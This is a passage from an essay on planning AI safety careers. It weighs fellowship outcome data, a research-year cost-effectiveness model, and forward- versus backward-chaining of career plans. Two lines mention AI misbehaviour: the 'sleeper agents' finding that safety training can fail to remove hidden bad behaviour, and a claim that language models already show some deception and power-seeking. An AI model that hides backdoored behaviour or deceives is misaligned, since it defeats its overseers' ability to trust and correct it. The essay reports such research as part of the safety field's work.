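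### How many go to work on capabilities

In its 2024 report, MATS put the share of alumni working on capabilities at 1.4%, or one person out of 72. It had first published 7%, then removed two people who finished the programme too late to be in scope and two who answered the survey late. Including the late answers gives three out of 74, or 4.1%. According to the answers MATS quotes, two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one describing the job as "alignment and pretraining", and the third was helping safety-minded start-ups at an incubator.

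These numbers are tiny, and they depend on how people classify themselves. Most alumni on the safety teams of AI companies ticked the box for alignment. Clay's outside estimate, which covers all nine fellowships, is that about 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, were at leading AI companies in jobs that weren't explicitly on a safety team. Some of those may be in policy or operations. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

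Someone from MATS commented under Bergal's post that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which suggests a higher share in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, about 10% are in capabilities. The difference might come from later cohorts, a broader definition, or alumni who didn't answer in 2024. A newer MATS survey, which 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025, doesn't resolve this. In an analysis of the results, the table for one cohort of 18 shows 94% working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories, while the text says that 50–80% or more of respondents generally work at AI safety organisations. At least one of these figures is a mistake or uses a very odd definition.

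A funder who wants to know whether these programmes do harm would learn more from a list of alumni's employers and teams than from another survey. Most of this information is public, and MATS said in 2024 that it was compiling such a list.

### Who would have come anyway

In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about the programme's counterfactual impact. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Of those who had published, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, and another 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. Only 8% of respondents thought the programme had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications.

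*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, counts MATS among the most transparent programmes it covers, but objects that "possibly" and "probably" are very different answers and that MATS has no comparison group. Its author was most struck that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have found another way into the field, but their willingness to attend unpaid doesn't show that they could have managed without MATS, because they would still have had a mentor.

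Alumni can also misjudge what the programme did for them. When MATS asked in 2025 how it had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger CV. Better skills add something to the field, while a stronger CV may only move a job from one good candidate to another. It does also save the employer some work in identifying good candidates. In the 2024 survey, one person thought MATS had steered them into technical research but was less than 70% sure this was good.

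Kidd argues that the alternative to MATS is worse than its critics imagine. He thinks that without it, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would struggle to grow even with more money. He says many of the people MATS rejects are very capable and can't find anything better. He also says the programme aims more to get strong people into the field sooner than to find people who would never have come.

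His description of the rejected applicants suggests a way to check. To use invented numbers, if 80% of fellows are working in AI safety two years later, and so are 60% of the applicants who only just missed out, the programme has probably raised the chance of working in AI safety by about 20 percentage points for people near the cut-off. This comparison is fair only if the two groups were about equally good at the start, and there is some evidence that they are. MATS (2026) studied its own selection process and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. In the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. Somebody could look up all of them in 2028. BlueDot could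 also look up the 108 people it turned down in 2022.

Readers of the audit argued about whether to go further and choose fellows by lottery from among the best applicants. Kidd opposed this, saying that mentors volunteer their time and won't take fellows they didn't choose, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time if powerful AI is only a few years away. Others pointed out that following up rejected applicants doesn't require a lottery or make any cohort worse. One programme, ML4Good, published its own assessment in response to the audit and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

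Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a more serious difficulty. In their experience, the best three people in a group of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and selectors can usually see roughly who they will be. You learn almost nothing about those three by comparing the fifteenth person with the sixteenth. The founder of Apollo may be one of these exceptional participants. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the programme. If that is right, a study that found no effect at the cut-off could still miss most of the good MATS has done. But this also means that the case for MATS depends heavily on a few people's stories about their own lives.

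Programmes rarely pay for outside evaluations. One exception is AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in small teams, which commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. When comparing the camp with other programmes, Arb's author put its cost at about $30,000 per new researcher. That is several times BlueDot's £7,500, but BlueDot's figure counts everyone who works on AI safety, not only researchers. Kidd suspects the camp commissioned the study because it was having trouble raising money. He says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but has never published the results.

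### From a career to useful output

Publications are the usual measure of what people produce once they have a job in the field. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls them the most downstream outcome MATS can measure for its fellows, but a narrow one. MATS reports that by early 2026 its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. That is about one paper for every three fellows and an average of about 50 citations per paper, though a few papers could account for most of the citations.

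More detail is available for the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, after the main winter programme. MATS reports that 75% of them published their results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code, and that 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, which is about 15 of the 36. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But a third were doing independent research, 17% hadn't found employment, and only 6%, or about two people, were at technical safety organisations. The last figure is probably the most relevant for somebody whose chain depends on a company or research group adopting their work, although five months is early to judge.

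In the survey of the first four programmes, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% of alumni had written. Some LessWrong posts have been influential, and a post can reach the right reader faster than a journal article, but a post needs no review to count as a publication.

MATS also reports that mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme thought 77% of 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 16% could found a research organisation. These are opinions about the scholars' potential from people who had just spent months working with them. They would be more useful if MATS published how many scholars have since done either.

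None of these figures measures whether the research was useful for safety. This matters because, as Ren and colleagues' benchmark results suggest, a paper can report progress on "alignment" that would have come from a bigger model anyway. A stricter measure would count the papers that led a company to change a safeguard or that a regulator cited in explaining a decision. Once the reports on Apollo's work inside OpenAI are out, someone could trace that case from a MATS fellowship to a company's decision.

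### Counting in research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes, commissioned a model to combine both steps into one number. The model estimates how much research a programme will add and divides that by the programme's cost. The unit of research is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models that are hard to fool with doctored inputs).

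Everything else gets a weight relative to that. The Center for AI Safety counts an hour of a professor's work as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the modellers calculate

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI) dt

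where s is the weight for the type of researcher, a is the weight for ability, and the integral runs over the 60 years after the programme. They do this twice, once with the programme and once without it, and take the difference.

In their simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists and gets each of them to move 1% of their research from irrelevant subjects to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Without the programme they would have produced nothing that counts. With it, each produces 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 QARYs, so the total is 60 and the cost-effectiveness is 600 QARYs per million dollars. The real programmes came out like this:

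| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, an undergraduate course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
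| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The most cost-effective programme is the social, where a research year costs about $35. The least is Atlas, where it costs over $200,000, about 6,000 times as much. The Center was judging some of its own programmes and may have favoured them, but its undergraduate course did badly, and the modellers say they leaned towards optimism about programmes that other people ran. They call the results a starting point for discussion.

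The results depend heavily on the subject-matter weights, which came from asking practitioners and adjusting their answers for consistency. The modellers also scored a hypothetical prize much like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in awards and a subject-matter weight of 100 instead of 10. They estimated that it would produce 9,900 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 390 for the Challenge. The Center estimates that switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold. It acknowledges in a footnote that its method for this was not robust, and that someone should compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

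### The discount rate

The modellers treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, mainly because new subfields often grow exponentially at first. One more person in a field of three can shape what everybody does later, which is much harder in a field of 300. They suggest that if research on the inner workings of neural networks had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They think a 30% yearly discount is also plausible, especially for anybody who expects powerful AI soon.

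A third-year undergraduate needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At a 20% annual discount, a research year eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a research year today, so it takes about six of them to match one now. At a 30% discount, it takes about 17.

Some people would give the discount the opposite sign, because they think the most valuable safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. If research gains 20% in value each year, a year of research done eight years from now is worth 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, years of research done today. The Center for AI Safety replies that language models already show some deception and power-seeking, so people can study these problems now.

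The value of a future PhD's research differs by a factor of about 26 between these two views. That hardly affects a choice between two conference events, because both influence research that starts immediately, but it can reverse a choice between training students and persuading professionals. The graduate faced the same choice when she compared studying first with applying now. A smooth discount may still overvalue future research for somebody who expects the important decisions before 2030. The students modelled in 2023 would finish their PhDs in about 2031, so on that view most of their research would come too late to count.

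### What readers made of the numbers

The result for the social event drew the most surprise. One reader calculated from the code that the average attendee would add about half a QARY, or half a year of a scientist's research, from one evening at a conference. The modellers had assumed that the event made attendees' research about 25% more relevant, and the reader couldn't see where that figure came from. They had also counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The reader acknowledged that the Center might know of a particularly valuable collaboration that began there.

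Half a year does seem far too much. But the event cost only about $15 a head, so to do as well per dollar as paying a scientist for a year, it would have to add only about six hours of an average scientist's research per attendee. That seems possible if even a few of the 300 or so people there changed what they worked on. So cheap events may be a good use of money even though the figure of 29,000 isn't credible. But the Center can hold only so many socials at NeurIPS, and the modellers expected returns from extra spending to fall faster for the social than for the workshop.

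Other readers asked how one scientist, paid for one year, could produce 84 research years. One of the modellers explained that they had imagined a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a subject worth ten times as much, which gives 100, and had then taken off a little for time and productivity. For the PhD student, they halved the 100 for inexperience, then divided the result by ten because a student is not yet a scientist. Five years of that, discounted by about half, comes to roughly 12.5 by hand and 8.7 in the full model. This explains the arithmetic, but not whether anybody can reliably find and hire a scientist ten times better than average. Another reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own opinions. The answer matters more than any single objection, because a careful formula can't make up for guessed inputs.

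The AI Safety Camp assessment applied the unit to a programme that the Center hadn't modelled. It assumed that each new researcher does ten QARYs of work, which at $30,000 per researcher comes to 333 per million dollars. A commenter objected that at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years of research today. The author then used 4.5 QARYs for ten years of work, assumed that half of the recruits would become scientists, and left out the engineers. These changes lowered the figure to about 75, and the author thought a three-year delay before the recruits started would halve it again. The revision took two short comments and cut the estimate by almost 90%, without using any new facts about the camp. The new estimate puts the camp between the undergraduate course and the student group.

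### Why the model stops at research

The Center for AI Safety chose not to estimate how much each programme lowers the probability of catastrophe, because this would have required strong assumptions about how extra research makes the world safer. It agrees that such estimates would make very different programmes easier to compare. But the number of researchers a programme reaches, and what they work on, are easier to find out and influence, so organisers can learn from them sooner.

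That is a reasonable choice for somebody comparing two ways to produce research, because if every QARY lowers the risk by the same amount, the ranking doesn't depend on that amount. Suppose, to invent a number, that each QARY lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. The student group's 50 QARYs then lower it by 50 in a million, and the workshop's 360 lower it by 360 in a million. If the true value were a hundred times smaller, the workshop would still lower the probability about seven times as much as the student group.

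But the value of a research year depends on whether anybody uses the work, and the unit doesn't account for this. A year spent on a monitor that OpenAI installs is worth far more than a year on an equally clever one that no company ever hears about, yet the two count the same if they have the same subject and the same kind of author. If companies ignore outside research on some problem, a programme that adds 1,000 QARYs on that problem doesn't lower the risk, but it would still come near the top of the table. In the graduate's own chain, the weakest links were the ones after the research was done.

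The modellers suggest ways to extend their work, such as estimating how research years lead to highly cited papers or to lower risk, or setting a fixed exchange rate between a QARY and other goals. Comparing a workshop with a campaign for a new law would require such a rate, because the model gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. For example, the two lawyers the graduate hopes to recruit would add no QARYs, even if Congress passed their bill.

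## Starting from available opportunities

The graduate has so far started from the endpoint and then tried to fit her own situation to it. But she already has some opportunities. The fellowship has offered her a job, a DNA supplier in her city has offered her one writing software for its orders, and one of her old professors now works for a state legislator. She could instead ask which of these seems likely to lead somewhere good and leave the exact endpoint for later. This is forward-chaining, or what Swartz called a theory of action. He meant it as a criticism, but others have defended it well.

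### Building a general advantage

A LessWrong essay about backchaining in strategy accepts that the method works for tasks like preparing a presentation, where the speaker needs slides and the slides need figures, so the first job is to get the figures. But it argues against backchaining from distant goals, using chess as its main example. Good players collect advantages that help in almost any ending, such as extra pieces, and start planning a particular checkmate once the position is simple enough. They don't decide on the first move to win with a king and rook against a lone king on the left edge of the board. People can't reason back through that many moves, and a player set on that ending would pass up better chances along the way.

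In AI safety, the equivalent of an extra piece might be savings, technical skill, a good reputation or a wide network. Someone who accepts the chess argument would tell the graduate to build these up, because nobody in 2026 knows which decisions will matter in 2031.

A reader objected that chess is a toy example, and a reply gave the Imperial Japanese Navy as another example. Its planners expected a war with the United States to end in one great battle between the fleets, because victory at Tsushima in 1905 had won Japan its war with Russia. They worked backward from that battle to a war plan, and from the plan to the types of ships to build. Japan's submarines concentrated on wearing down the American fleet before the battle, so they did little against American shipping, and Japan protected its own shipping badly. The US Navy had started with similar ideas, but its losses at Pearl Harbor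 forced it to find another strategy. It advanced from island to island, gaining a little each time, and didn't depend on any particular battle taking place.

Japan's defeat is weaker evidence against backchaining than it looks, because American industry was so much larger that Japan might have lost with any strategy. One commenter argued that the backward reasoning had been useful up to a point. Japan wanted to stop western powers from breaking up its empire, and it could do that through diplomacy, deterrence, victory on land or control of the sea, which are few enough options for a planner to consider each one. If only a decisive naval victory gave Japan a decent chance, its planners may have reasoned correctly and lost anyway. Another reader blamed a lack of lateral thinking, arguing that the planners should have imagined many ways of losing the war. This reader added that people who reason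 forward can be just as narrow, for instance by thinking about air power but never sea power.

The same reader offered a case that favours backchaining. North Vietnam's 1968 Tet Offensive was a military defeat, so anybody trying to build a general advantage would have advised against it. But it demoralised the American public, which the reader thought eventually won the North the war. If American planners had asked how South Vietnam could still lose, they might have seen that losing public support at home was one of the few ways left.

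Chess players know that an extra rook is an advantage because the side with it has won so many games, but there is no such record for careers in AI safety. Friends at AI companies might help the graduate influence those companies, or might make her reluctant to criticise them. The reader similarly said that intuitions about general advantage are probably least reliable for technologies nobody has built yet. To make it easier to check whether a skill or contact would be an advantage, she can name several endpoints that would each need it. If she can't name any, she has little reason to call it an advantage.

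Another commenter suggested working backward at several levels of detail. Someone who wants to sell a software company may first need to release a new version, which may require fixing a particular bug today, but they don't need to plan next year's version line by line. On the graduate's sheet, the steps closest to the law could stay rough for now, while this month's steps should be exact. That answers part of the chess argument, since she can keep an endpoint in mind without committing to every move.

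### When each direction is cheaper

One of the essay's readers thought the distance to the goal mattered less than the number of branches on the way back from it. If each step back from the goal has two possible earlier steps, going back six steps gives 2⁶, or 64, paths to check. If each step forward from the present offers ten options, going forward six steps gives 10⁶, or 1,000,000. Starting from the goal takes much less work in this case, but starting from the present would take much less if the numbers were swapped.

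*Why people predict backward or forward*, which presents research by the psychologists Paul Sharp and Eran Eldar, illustrates this with a maze on paper. If the maze has many dead ends and only one route to the exit, tracing back from the exit avoids the dead ends that would keep stopping somebody who started at the entrance. Working forward is easier at the start of a chess game, because White has 20 possible first moves and there are far too many possible checkmates to consider one by one. Working backward becomes more practical as pieces leave the board, and computers have used it to solve every ending with seven or fewer pieces.

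Endpoints in AI safety also vary in how many routes lead to them. OpenAI's leadership might hold back a model because its safety advisers recommend it, because a government orders it or because customers would object, and the graduate can look into each of those. "The public takes AI seriously" could come about in thousands of ways, so working backward from it hardly narrows her options. People also differ in how many options they start with. Someone with a mortgage and one job offer can just examine the offer, while a graduate who could move anywhere may need an endpoint to cut her options to a manageable number.

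When both directions branch a lot, it helps to search from both ends. With ten options per step and six steps, searching in one direction means checking about 1,000,000 paths. Searching three steps forward from the start and three steps back from the goal means checking 1,000 paths each way, or about 2,000 in total, and if a six-step route exists, the two searches will reach the same position. In general, the number of paths falls from bᵈ to about 2b^(d/2), where b is the number of options per step and d is the number of steps.

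Career planning fits this model only loosely. A program can look up whether both searches have reached the same position, but the graduate has to judge whether organising a student hackathon means she could run a fellowship for thirty people. Comparing each of 1,000 forward positions with each of 1,000 backward ones by hand would take 1,000,000 comparisons and save her nothing. Describing both in the same terms, such as skills and job titles, makes the matching easier. She also can't list all her options, because some of the best will come from people she hasn't met. The program can stop when it finds any route, but each of her steps might fail, so she wants a route that is likely to work. The arithmetic still gives her a reason to look a few steps ahead from her own position and a few steps back from the endpoint before filling in the middle.

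### What experiments on planning found

Psychologists have compared forward and backward planning, though with much shorter plans. Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, reported that people who planned backward were more motivated, expected more success and felt less time pressure. They ran five studies with about 300 university students in total, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*.

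*Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of the experiments. In one, 53 American undergraduates planned for a real exam by putting 15 study activities in order. Some students started with the first day of studying, and others started with the exam and worked back. They then rated how much effort they intended to make on a scale from 1 to 7, and the backward planners gave higher ratings. In the other experiment, 60 students at a Chinese business school ordered 15 activities to prepare for an imagined interview at their dream company, with a similar result.

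Another of the studies measured exam results, which are better evidence than an intention to work hard. *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (Ünlü, 2024), a master's thesis that summarises the experiments, notes that backward planners scored significantly higher even though both groups wanted similar grades. The benefit also depended on how complicated the plan was. Students preparing for a final exam saw the steps more clearly if they planned backward. For a midterm, which was simpler to plan, the direction made no difference to motivation, and backward planners felt more pressed for time.

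Park's explanation in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference* is that forward planners keep encountering alternative routes and lose sight of the essential steps, while backward planners only have to ask what the later step requires. This resembles the branching argument, but it can't fully explain the results of the two experiments with 15 fixed activities, because neither group had to come up with its own routes.

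Later results are mixed. Ünlü asked 104 people to plan a company event one or six months away by ordering 19 tasks. Backward planners rated the planning as more difficult than forward planners did (4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.39), and their plans were no clearer to them. But they expected more success and felt less time pressure, particularly when the event was six months away. Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, came closer to testing career planning. Undergraduates described their ideal future selves, in either the short or the long term, and planned how to get there. Three studies found some evidence that backward planning increased motivation for the short-term visions, but not for the long-term ones. Because the findings were inconsistent, Boulton advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

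People often underestimate how long a task will take. *Backward planning*, by Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, tested whether planning in reverse would help. In all four experiments, backward planners predicted later finishing dates, and in the fourth, which used real projects, their predictions were less biased. According to Ünlü, they didn't finish any sooner. The effect on predictions may be the most useful finding for the graduate, because planning back from the end of the current Congress may give her a more realistic idea of whether she will be ready in time.

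*Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (Sharp and Eldar, 2024) studied whether people predict forward or backward when nobody tells them how to plan. The six preregistered experiments had 1,299 participants. They learned over many trials which emojis tended to lead to which others, and then chose actions to reach an emoji that would give them a large reward. Some versions had more possible later emojis than earlier ones, which makes backward prediction take less computation, and others had fewer.

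The researchers compared two models of how people might store what they had learned. A successor representation records which events tend to follow the present one, and a predecessor representation records which events tend to come before a future one. People's choices fitted the predecessor model when later emojis outnumbered earlier ones, and the successor model when they didn't. This held even when reaching the reward took two actions. So people seem able to reason in whichever direction takes less effort, at least in a small system they have already learned.

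Neither group of researchers tested the graduate's situation. Students know roughly how to prepare for an exam, and the emoji players had practised before they had to plan. The graduate has to work out the steps, several of which depend on strangers, and it may take years to learn whether she was right. The experiments also gave people their goals, so they can't show which direction of planning leads people to choose better goals.

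To tell the two kinds of prediction apart, Sharp and Eldar made some starting emojis appear more often than others. A person who predicts backward asks which start usually came before the reward, and so tends to favour common starts, even if a rarer one leads to the reward more reliably.

The same mistake is easy to make with careers. One LessWrong commenter suggested that someone who wants to be president could look at past presidents' résumés. Suppose 1,000 people do a fellowship and 50 of them get jobs at research groups, while 50 people work for a legislator and 10 of them get such jobs. Five out of six of the people hired came through the fellowship, even though those who worked for a legislator were four times as likely to be hired.

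### Ideas, execution and fit

Ethan Perez, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, recommended both backchaining and forward-chaining to researchers in an interview published as *How I select alignment research projects*. In a later comment, he called forward-chaining controversial among people on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, but less so among researchers who work on language models. He likes it partly because he thinks some existing research agendas are fairly promising and have too few people working on them, so someone who works quickly and well might double the amount of good work on one. Perez says forward-chaining is the wrong approach for researchers who think the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve.

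He guesses that people disagree about this partly because they disagree about what is holding alignment back. If it's a shortage of people to carry out good ideas, a newcomer can pick an idea and get to work. But if good ideas are scarce, a newcomer has more reason to start from the problem and work backward. Perez has done that too, for example in his team's work on "sleeper agents", which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove bad behaviour hidden in a model.

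One reader replied that Perez was not a good example of someone who chooses good projects. Perez's own first caveat was that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice. The two points are similar, because anyone who carries out an existing agenda relies on its designer to have chosen a good endpoint. If the designer chose badly, doing the work faster won't help much. A newcomer should therefore still trace the agenda to an endpoint once, which takes much less time than inventing a new agenda.

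Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gives another reason to start from the person. In the Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he writes that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else, so most of the good they can do will come through a full-time job. He thinks it's bad to rush into a safety job that is a mediocre fit, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great one. He also advises people to keep their options open, because it's hard to predict which skills will be useful. He thinks it is worth a lot of effort to become financially and psychologically able to change jobs when a big opportunity comes.

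Fit affects more than one link. Someone who is well suited to a job is more likely to get it and more likely to do something in it that the next candidate wouldn't. In the graduate's table, those links were 0.2 and 0.3. If a better-fitting job doubled both, to 0.4 and 0.6, her total would be four times as high.

But Karnofsky starts from the risk as well as the person. Before listing any jobs, he sets out four ways to reduce the risk: alignment research, monitored standards, careful and successful AI companies, and security good enough to prevent the theft of a powerful model. He then connects jobs to those aims, and readers choose among them by skill. He also warns readers not to assume that their work helps just because it is called safety research, and suggests taking a day every few months to think about how it fits the bigger picture.

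Starting from available opportunities and backchaining from catastrophe reduction can both lead to information security. Karnofsky thought AI companies were struggling to hire good security staff, and newcomers can learn the work in a large profession outside AI. A person who enjoys it can start now in an ordinary company and still have a specific way to help later.

His advice to wait is harder to apply now. In 2023 he put the chance of AI that could automate science within about 15 years at "more than 10%". Someone who expects the important decisions to be made before 2030 can't wait many years for an ideal job. They might do better to take a job that fits them fairly well and meets a specific need this year.

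### How MATS began

MATS, where Kidd works, is the best-known success for people who favour starting from what is available. Stanford students started it alongside their full-time studies. Two of the organisers, Warlop and Zhang, were doing something close to what they already knew how to do. ARM Fund, which helped pay for the second round, writes that they had already worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They had also run one round of MATS.

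Kidd, who later joined them as an organiser, had entered the pilot after two research institutes turned him down. That doesn't look like part of a long-term plan to run a fellowship.

Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that a rule against working on MATS early on "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". He was comparing MATS with Redwood, so he was probably thinking of a rule that favours doing research over training researchers. Backchaining wouldn't necessarily have ruled MATS out. Someone working backward in 2021 from the goal of more good safety research could have found that newcomers needed mentors, and that busy mentors needed someone else to run a programme. Students who had just run research programmes were well placed to do that. MATS is therefore at least as good an example of an opportunity matching a need as of ignoring endpoints.

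People also chose this example after it had worked. By Bergal's account, students and funders tried many other retreats, bootcamps and courses in those years, and the people who ran the ones that faded have less reason to write about them. A fair test of the rule would need a list of all the similar programmes that started around the same time, with each one's cost and outcome.

Even a long list of failures wouldn't prove the rule right. Suppose there were 20 such programmes, each with a $100,000 pilot, and 19 of them achieved nothing. The rule would have been right 19 times out of 20, but it would also have prevented the one success. If that success was worth more than the $2 million the pilots cost in total, people were right to try them.

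This only works if failures show up early and do little harm. A pilot takes a few months, and its funders can see how it went before giving more. Open Philanthropy did roughly this with MATS, making a first grant in November 2021 and then giving $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. It gave another $1,538,000 for the third. A newcomer who starts a PhD because a place is available may not find out for five years that nobody needed the research, and a company that speeds up AI can do harm before anyone finds out whether it will help. The graduate has much more reason to experiment with a six-week project than with a PhD or a company like that.

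### Matching two lists

The graduate can combine the two directions by making two lists. The first list has everything she could start in the next couple of months, including jobs with no obvious connection to AI safety. The second has what two or three endpoints still need, which she finds out by asking the people working on them. She describes the entries on both lists as skills or tasks so that she can compare them, then looks for matches.

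In *Complementary Inputs to Utopia*, Nottingham recommends a similar check that the forward and backward chains meet. Nottingham borrows the economic idea that extra machines are useless without enough workers to run them. Some contributions to a good future also do nothing on their own, so for each match, the graduate should write down what else has to be in place and how likely that is.

Her first endpoint is the federal screening law, and her second is a similar rule in her own state. Suppose she asks a lobbying group what is missing. It says that small suppliers will tell legislators they can't afford the screening, and nobody has good figures on what it costs. Her lists then match up like this:

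| Available now | What an endpoint needs | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Software job at a DNA supplier | Figures on what screening costs a small supplier | Good, if the supplier lets her publish them |
| Six weeks with the state legislator | A sponsor for the state rule | Possible, but six weeks may be too short |
| Job at the fellowship | A lawyer to draft the federal bill | Weak, unless she can recruit lawyers |
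| Introductory course on AI risk | Nothing on the list | None |

She could easily have missed the supplier job if she had worked in only one direction. When she worked backward from the law, she got to a job at a research group and stopped there. Working forward, she would probably have seen it as an ordinary software job. The cost figures would help with both endpoints, so they would still be useful if Congress did nothing.

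She can compare this route with the 4.2 in 10 million from her original plan. She already has the offer, so she can leave out the links for learning the skill and being hired. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the supplier lets her publish the figures and a 0.5 chance that nobody else would have produced them. If the later links stay the same, the total is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 15 in 10 million. That is more than three times her original estimate, though she made up these numbers too. She might also have the figures by the summer of 2027, a year before she expected to start her first research job.

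The result depends heavily on whether the supplier will let her publish. The job beats the original plan only if the chance of getting permission is above about 8%, and she can ask the manager before she accepts. The federal law still needs a draft and Republican votes, so she should ask the lobbying group about both. If the manager says no, she can see whether the legislator would keep her longer than six weeks. If nothing on her lists matches, she can take the cheapest option that might serve several endpoints and rewrite both lists in six months.

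## How backchaining misleads

On the graduate's sheet, the supplier job now scores 15 in 10 million and her original plan scores 4.2 in 10 million. Even if her arithmetic is right, these scores could be badly wrong, because she chose the links, the numbers and the endpoint herself. People who plan this way tend to make the same few mistakes, which can make a plan look much better or worse than it is.

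### Chains written after the decision

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who blogs on LessWrong, calls one of these mistakes "fake backchaining". In her example of real backchaining, a person who wants to eat ice cream needs to have some in the house, so they plan to drive to the shop, remember that they have no car, and order a delivery instead. In the fake version, they keep the plan to drive and add "I own a car" as the step before it. The steps still fit together, but the plan can't work because the person has overlooked the false step. In a more obvious form, someone picks the action first, reasons forward to a good result, and then presents the reasoning in reverse.

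Suppose a student organiser enjoys running weekend retreats. The organiser writes down a backchain in which an AI company adopts a better safeguard because it hired a good researcher, who decided to enter the field at a retreat. Nobody from the last three retreats has applied to an AI company, but the organiser gives this little thought.

Van Nostrand's test is to point out the flaw and see how the person reacts. Someone who is honest but bad at planning will be delighted to find an easier way to reach the goal. A fake backchainer will get angry, be unable to pay attention, or look attentive and change nothing. She admits that a fake backchainer can be hard to tell from a good planner getting terrible advice. An organiser who has heard the same objection ten times may also sound irritated, so the plan is better evidence than the organiser's mood. A month later, an honest organiser should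 have changed the guest list or found figures that answer the critic. An organiser who instead says the retreat was really about building a community has changed the goal to keep the activity.

Fabricated chains make safetywashing easier because they give funders the theory of change they ask for and, as with the safety benchmarks, nobody has to lie. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* requires a plan to answer "who does what, when, how and why?", and the "why" includes whether each actor's motives make sense. The organiser could answer most of these questions but would struggle to explain why a company would hire a student because of one weekend. A reviewer can also ask which activities the organiser rejected. Someone who really started from the company's safeguards would have considered other ways to influence them and could explain why a retreat was better.

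Thinking of the activity first isn't a fault. Van Nostrand planned a review of the research on stimulants because somebody suggested it, and she had reasoned forward only to the point that it could make people who work on existential risk more effective. She says so openly, and she would probably rank forward-chaining plus a rough calculation above intuition alone.

For new, independent work, she also ranks real backchaining above curiosity without a plan, and curiosity above fake backchaining. She thinks curious people pick up information that improves their later plans, while fake backchainers resist changing their minds. In her view, most attempts to move people from curiosity to real backchaining push them into the fake kind. This is only her impression, but if she is right, a funder who demands a complete chain from every applicant will get a lot of invented ones. The funder could let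 applicants say that they started with the idea and haven't worked out the last few links.

### Multiplying numbers that are too low

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

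The low forecast may have been reasonable at the time, since Trump surprised many people. The likelier mistake was to leave the later stages at 50%. A candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so he has a better chance at the next. If he has a 50% chance of passing the first stage, and passing it raises his chance at each of the other five to 80%, his overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. That is about ten times the 1.6% he would have with a 50% chance at every stage.

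A LessWrong commenter gave the extreme case of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Multiplying a third by itself 100 times gives a practically zero chance of drawing 100 blue ones. But if the first bean is blue, all the others must be too, so the chance is one third.

The graduate's formula uses the probability of each link given the earlier ones, but even someone who knows this can easily estimate a link without assuming the earlier ones hold. She gave a 0.1 chance that her result would bear on a decision and another 0.1 that the decision would then change. If her result does bear on a decision, an aide has probably asked for it and wants to use it, so the second number might be 0.3. That would raise her total from 4.2 to 12.6 in 10 million.

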